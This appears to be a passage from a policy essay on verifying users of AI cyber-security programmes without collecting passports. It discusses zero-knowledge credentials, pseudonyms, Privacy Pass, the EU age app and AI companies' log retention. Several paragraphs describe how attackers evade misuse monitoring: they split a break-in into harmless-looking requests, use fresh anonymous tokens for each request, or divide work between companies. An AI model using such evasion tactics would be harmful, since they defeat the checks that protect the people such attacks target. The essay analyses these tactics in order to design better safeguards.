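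1. The tester passes the exam and shows the professional body her passport. Her phone generates a long random secret and sends the body a sealed version of it.
2. The body signs a credential containing the sealed secret, her name, her level of certification and an expiry date. It never sees the secret itself.
3. She applies to an AI company, which asks her to prove that she holds a current certificate from this body.
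4. Her phone produces a proof that she does. It leaves out her name, her certificate number and the signature.
5. The company checks the proof against the body's public key, without contacting the body, and opens her account.

Choosing which facts to show is called selective disclosure. Some digital IDs do this with ordinary signatures, but each signature is a unique number. A verifier that sees the same signature twice can tell that the same ID was presented twice, even if the holder's name stays hidden. An issuer can prevent this by giving each holder a batch of single-use credentials.

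A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove to a verifier that a statement is true, such as "I hold a valid signature from this body on a certificate that hasn't expired", without showing the signature or revealing anything else.

The AI company now has no passport to misuse. The professional body would keep a register of its members anyway, and it doesn't learn which of them use AI models. Kolas makes the fair objection that such systems still need somebody to check identities earlier in the chain, and that this checker can be hacked. But in this example, the check creates no new store of passports if the body deletes its copy after the exam.

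### One pseudonym for each programme

The proof in step 4 would let the tester open a hundred accounts, since the company couldn't tell one certified tester from another. Her phone therefore also computes a pseudonym:

**N = F(s, P)**

Here *s* is her secret, *P* is the name of the programme and *F* is a keyed function, which always gives the same output for the same secret and name. Without the secret, nobody can predict the output or work backwards from it.

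One common way to build *F* is to turn the programme's name into a number, raise it to the power of the secret, and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. To illustrate with small numbers, suppose the prime is 23 and the tester's secret is 7. Company A's programme name becomes 2 and company B's becomes 6.

- At company A her pseudonym is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ (128) is divided by 23.
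- At company B it is 3, the remainder when 6⁷ (279,936) is divided by 23.

She must also prove to company A that she knows the secret behind 13, because anyone could copy the number. She picks a random number, say 5, and sends the remainder of 2⁵, which is 9. The company replies with a random challenge, say 3. She calculates 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. Because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, she sends only the remainder of 26 divided by 11, which is 4. The company then checks that 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder, and both leave 16.

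The company learns nothing about the secret, because any secret, combined with a suitable random number, could have produced the answer 4. Someone who didn't know the secret could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, which would work once in 11 tries with these numbers and practically never with the enormous ones real systems use. The full proof also shows that the credential the body signed contains the same secret.

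If the tester tries to open a second account with company A, her phone produces the same pseudonym, 13, and the company refuses. If company A bans 13, she can't return under another email address. But if the two companies compare their lists, they can't tell that 13 and 3 belong to the same person.

All this depends on each person having only one secret. When the professional body renews a certificate, it must put the old secret in the new one, or every ban would end at renewal. The choice of *P* matters just as much, because two companies that both used the name "AI safety" would see the same pseudonym and could match their users. Changing a single line of text could thus turn separate programmes into a joint register. To prevent this, the phone should tie the name to the company's web address and refuse to compute a pseudonym for a name that several companies share.

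### Theft, lending and small groups

A professional body that expels a tester has to cancel a credential it can't see her using. It could issue credentials that last 30 days and decline to renew hers, which would leave her with access for up to a month. Or it could publish a list of cancelled credentials, and verifiers could require a zero-knowledge proof that the holder's credential isn't on it. The second method ends her access immediately but is harder to build.

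If a thief takes the tester's phone, she reports it and the body cancels the credential. A replacement with a new secret would give her a new pseudonym, so a banned tester could falsely report a theft and start again. The body could limit replacements or keep a backup of the secret that only the tester can open. The AI company can't solve this alone because it doesn't know who she is.

Lending is harder to stop. A secure chip in the phone can prevent the tester from copying her secret, but she can still hand over the phone or run a friend's requests through her account. Ordinary ID checks have the same weakness. The pseudonym at least limits each tester to one account per programme, and she loses her own access if a friend misuses that account.

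The mathematics prevents matching even if the professional body and the AI company pool their records, because the body never saw the secret. But they may still be able to match people in other ways, such as by timing. If the body issues one credential at 10:02 and a new account appears at 10:03, the connection is fairly obvious. Collecting the credential weeks before using it would make the connection harder to spot.

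A few details can also identify someone in a small group. Suppose the body has certified 4,000 testers, 200 of them at the top level (these figures are invented). Five of those 200 live in Portugal, and only one of the five has a certificate that expires in March. A company that asks for her level, country and expiry date has identified her without asking for her name. It should ask only whether the certificate is valid and at or above the required level.

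Payment is probably the biggest leak of identity in practice. Anthropic's cyber programme requires a paid plan, and a bank card carries a name. To stay anonymous, the tester would have to pay through an intermediary that didn't pass on her details.

Anonymity can also make misuse harder to investigate. If the tester attacks a hospital, the company can ban her, but it can't tell the police who she is. Some designs let a court order a separate keeper to reveal the person behind a pseudonym. The keeper then holds the key to a register, and the limits on using that key face the same pressures as any other purpose limit.

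### Privacy Pass, the EU app and personhood credentials

Privacy Pass is one of the most widely used systems of this kind. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, introduced it in 2017 so that people who browse anonymously wouldn't have to keep solving puzzles to prove they weren't bots. A user who passes one check receives a batch of tokens that the issuer has signed without seeing them. The user later spends one token per visit, and the issuer can't tell which user received it. The Internet Engineering Task Force published Privacy Pass as a standard in 2024.

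The tokens are too anonymous for an AI access programme. Nobody can link one token to another, so a company couldn't ban a user who misbehaved, and people can collect tokens to sell. An issuer could also track users by signing each person's tokens with a different key, so users need a way to confirm that everyone gets the same key.

Duball's *European Commission's age verification app 'technically ready,' rollout to come* reports that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced in April 2026 that the EU's age-verification app was "technically ready". According to TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity*, the phone scans the user's ID and stores the data locally. When a website asks for proof of age, the user scans a code with the app, which shares with the site only whether the user meets the age requirement.

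*When Regulators Build the Age Verification App* (2026), an article by the law firm King & Spalding, says that researchers found vulnerabilities within hours of the app's release. Paul Moore, a security consultant, claimed that he could hack a public version in under two minutes. TechRadar notes that he didn't dispute the privacy of the process itself. His attack was on the software around the proof, which matters because a sound proof doesn't help much if somebody else can use the app.

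In heise online's *EU age verification app*, Judith Simon of the University of Hamburg warns that real privacy requires unlinkability, and another expert says the app departs from established standards on important security criteria. Tibor Jager of the University of Wuppertal calls the check "trivial to circumvent" because users can pretend to be outside the EU. An AI company could avoid this problem by checking everyone who wanted a capability, wherever they were. Two weeks after the announcement, the European Commission (2026) urged member states to adopt the app quickly and to have independent experts examine its security.

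The proposal in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to what an AI programme needs. It describes a credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. Each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and each service must see a different pseudonym. Nobody should be able to link the pseudonyms, even if the issuers and services collude. To limit theft and transfer, credentials should expire or holders should re-authenticate regularly.

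Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust and no single body controls access. But this makes bans less effective, because someone who gets a credential from each of five accepted issuers can open five accounts and still have one left after four bans. An AI company could accept only one issuer per country or profession, but that would give the issuer a lot of power. The company would also need a second credential for professional skill, because proof that someone is a person doesn't show that they are qualified to test a power grid.

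These ideas are decades old but mostly haven't spread. Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) note in *πCreds* that decentralised credential systems "have seen limited deployment in practice". One reason is that somebody has to agree to issue the credentials. They propose that a language model read data from a person's existing accounts, such as email or code repositories, and certify a conclusion without disclosing the data.

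This could suit a bug-bounty hunter who belongs to no professional body. The model might read her email and certify that three companies had paid her for reporting flaws. But she might be able to plant misleading emails, and whoever chose the model could design it to leak extra facts through the credential. Breckenridge and colleagues study both attacks.

Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse digital IDs, and neither gives a reason. Accepting them would be a first step towards verifying people without building a reusable register, because a digital ID can often show one fact and hide the rest, while a photographed card shows everything on it. Photographs aren't obviously safer against fraud either. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI tools could already produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a matching licence.

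### Why detecting misuse needs linked logs

Even a perfect anonymous credential does not remove the activity log, which is the record most likely to be put to new uses. An AI company has a good reason to keep this log, because an attacker can split a break-in into 20 requests that each look harmless, such as listing a server's open ports, explaining an error message and shortening a script. To notice the attack, the company has to store the requests for a while and know that they came from the same source.

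Unlinkability prevents a company from connecting requests made by the same person. If an attacker split a harmful task into 20 harmless questions and used a fresh Privacy Pass token for each, the questions would appear to come from 20 different people. Giving each user a separate pseudonym for each programme is a compromise, because it links the requests to each other but not to a name. An attacker could still divide the work between two companies, and neither would see the whole pattern. A user can also be identified from what she writes about in a long log, even under a pseudonym.

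Anthropic settled this conflict in favour of logging when it released Fable 5. Until then, some organisations had zero data retention, meaning Anthropic discarded their prompts and answers at once. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that, from 9 June 2026, the company keeps prompts to its most capable models, and their answers, for 30 days on every platform where it offers those models. The document gives the examples of attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work, and of espionage and extortion campaigns that only become visible across many requests.

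The rule came with some protections. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as when an automated system has flagged something, and a log they can't alter records each access. The log is quite close to what an outside auditor would want, although Anthropic doesn't promise to show it to an auditor.

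According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep prompts and answers for up to two years, rather than thirty days, if its automated systems flag a session. Security work probably triggers more false alarms than most other work.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Banks, hospitals and law firms found the 30-day rule hard to accept because many of them face strict limits on who may see their data. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company consulted more than 100 organisations on the design.

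The customer stores the log in its own cloud account, encrypts it with its own keys and decides which of its staff may open it. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as the development of cyberweapons or the use of stolen passwords. If they find something, they alert the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic charges nothing extra, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer. The customer also needs staff to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

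In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) adds that the alerts contain no prompts or answers and no one at Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations. OpenAI is testing a similar system with early customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself would receive a narrowly defined safety signal, but not the underlying conversation.

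Anthropic's design shows that a company can look for patterns across sessions without keeping an archive of its customers' conversations. Anthropic employees can't browse the logs, and a hacker who broke into Anthropic's systems would find far fewer of them. Investigators would generally have to seek the content from the customer.

The design protects the organisation much better than the person typing. A tester's employer now holds a searchable record of everything she asked the model, under access rules it writes itself. The employer could use the record to measure her productivity or settle a dispute with her, much as the firm in Kornweitz's example turned its entrance system into a way to supervise staff. The design also doesn't change the identity check, so Persona would still hold the passport of the employee who submitted the application.

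There is also a safety gap, because a customer who is the attacker would receive the alert. Anthropic reduces this risk by vetting the organisations in its cyber programme, but its announcement doesn't explain what happens when a customer ignores an alert. It is also unclear whether the two-year exception for flagged conversations applies. Anthropic lists that exception under "Retention regardless of arrangement", which seems to conflict with the promise that only the customer keeps the data.

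Anthropic launched the service as a public beta in late November 2026. It works on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and support for Microsoft's is planned. In early December, the cyber programme's help page described it as not yet generally available. Customers using it can't submit large batches of requests or run the agents that Anthropic hosts.

Anthropic does not offer the new service to individuals, and it was already keeping conversations from its consumer plans before June. Persona therefore holds the passport details of a bug-bounty hunter with a personal subscription, and Anthropic holds her prompts, while a bank's security team can keep its prompts in-house.

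Extending the service to an individual user would be difficult. A bank has a compliance department and a reputation to protect, but a lone attacker who controlled her own log would delete it. Anthropic could refuse to answer unless the recent log was intact, and it could alert an independent reviewer instead of her. A pseudonym would let the reviewer ban her without learning her name.

### Would cheap private checks lead to more checks?

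Private proofs could make identity checks more common, because the high price and annoyance of document checks have limited their use. In an invented example, a website with a million users would gain $50,000 a year from checking their identities. Document checks at $1 each would cost $1 million, so the site doesn't run them. Private proofs at one cent each would cost $10,000, so the site would profit from checking everybody.

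A tool that removes the privacy objection to a check also removes a reason not to require one, and the EU's age-checking app gives this worry some support. When von der Leyen announced the app, she told the largest platforms that they had "no more excuses" for not checking ages. King & Spalding's article lists pornography, gambling and potentially social media among its intended uses.

People without a credential would suffer most. Someone whose phone is too old, or whose professional body doesn't issue credentials, might lose access to one service today and to 50 in a few years, even if no service had a record of them that anybody could misuse.

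Adler and colleagues argue that the alternative may be worse, because institutions that can't tell real users from AI-driven fakes may build identification systems that link people's legal names to everything they do online. If a check spreads to new uses, one that reveals nothing would do less damage than one that stores passports. Its spread would also be easier to undo, because there would be no records to find and delete.

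That reply works only if the private check replaces the document check. If an AI company accepted anonymous credentials for ordinary accounts but still demanded passports for cyber access, it would have added a check without removing one. The company should therefore introduce the credential first where it now collects passports, and stop collecting passports from anyone who has the credential. Requiring the credential anywhere else would need its own justification, because a check can be private and still be unnecessary.
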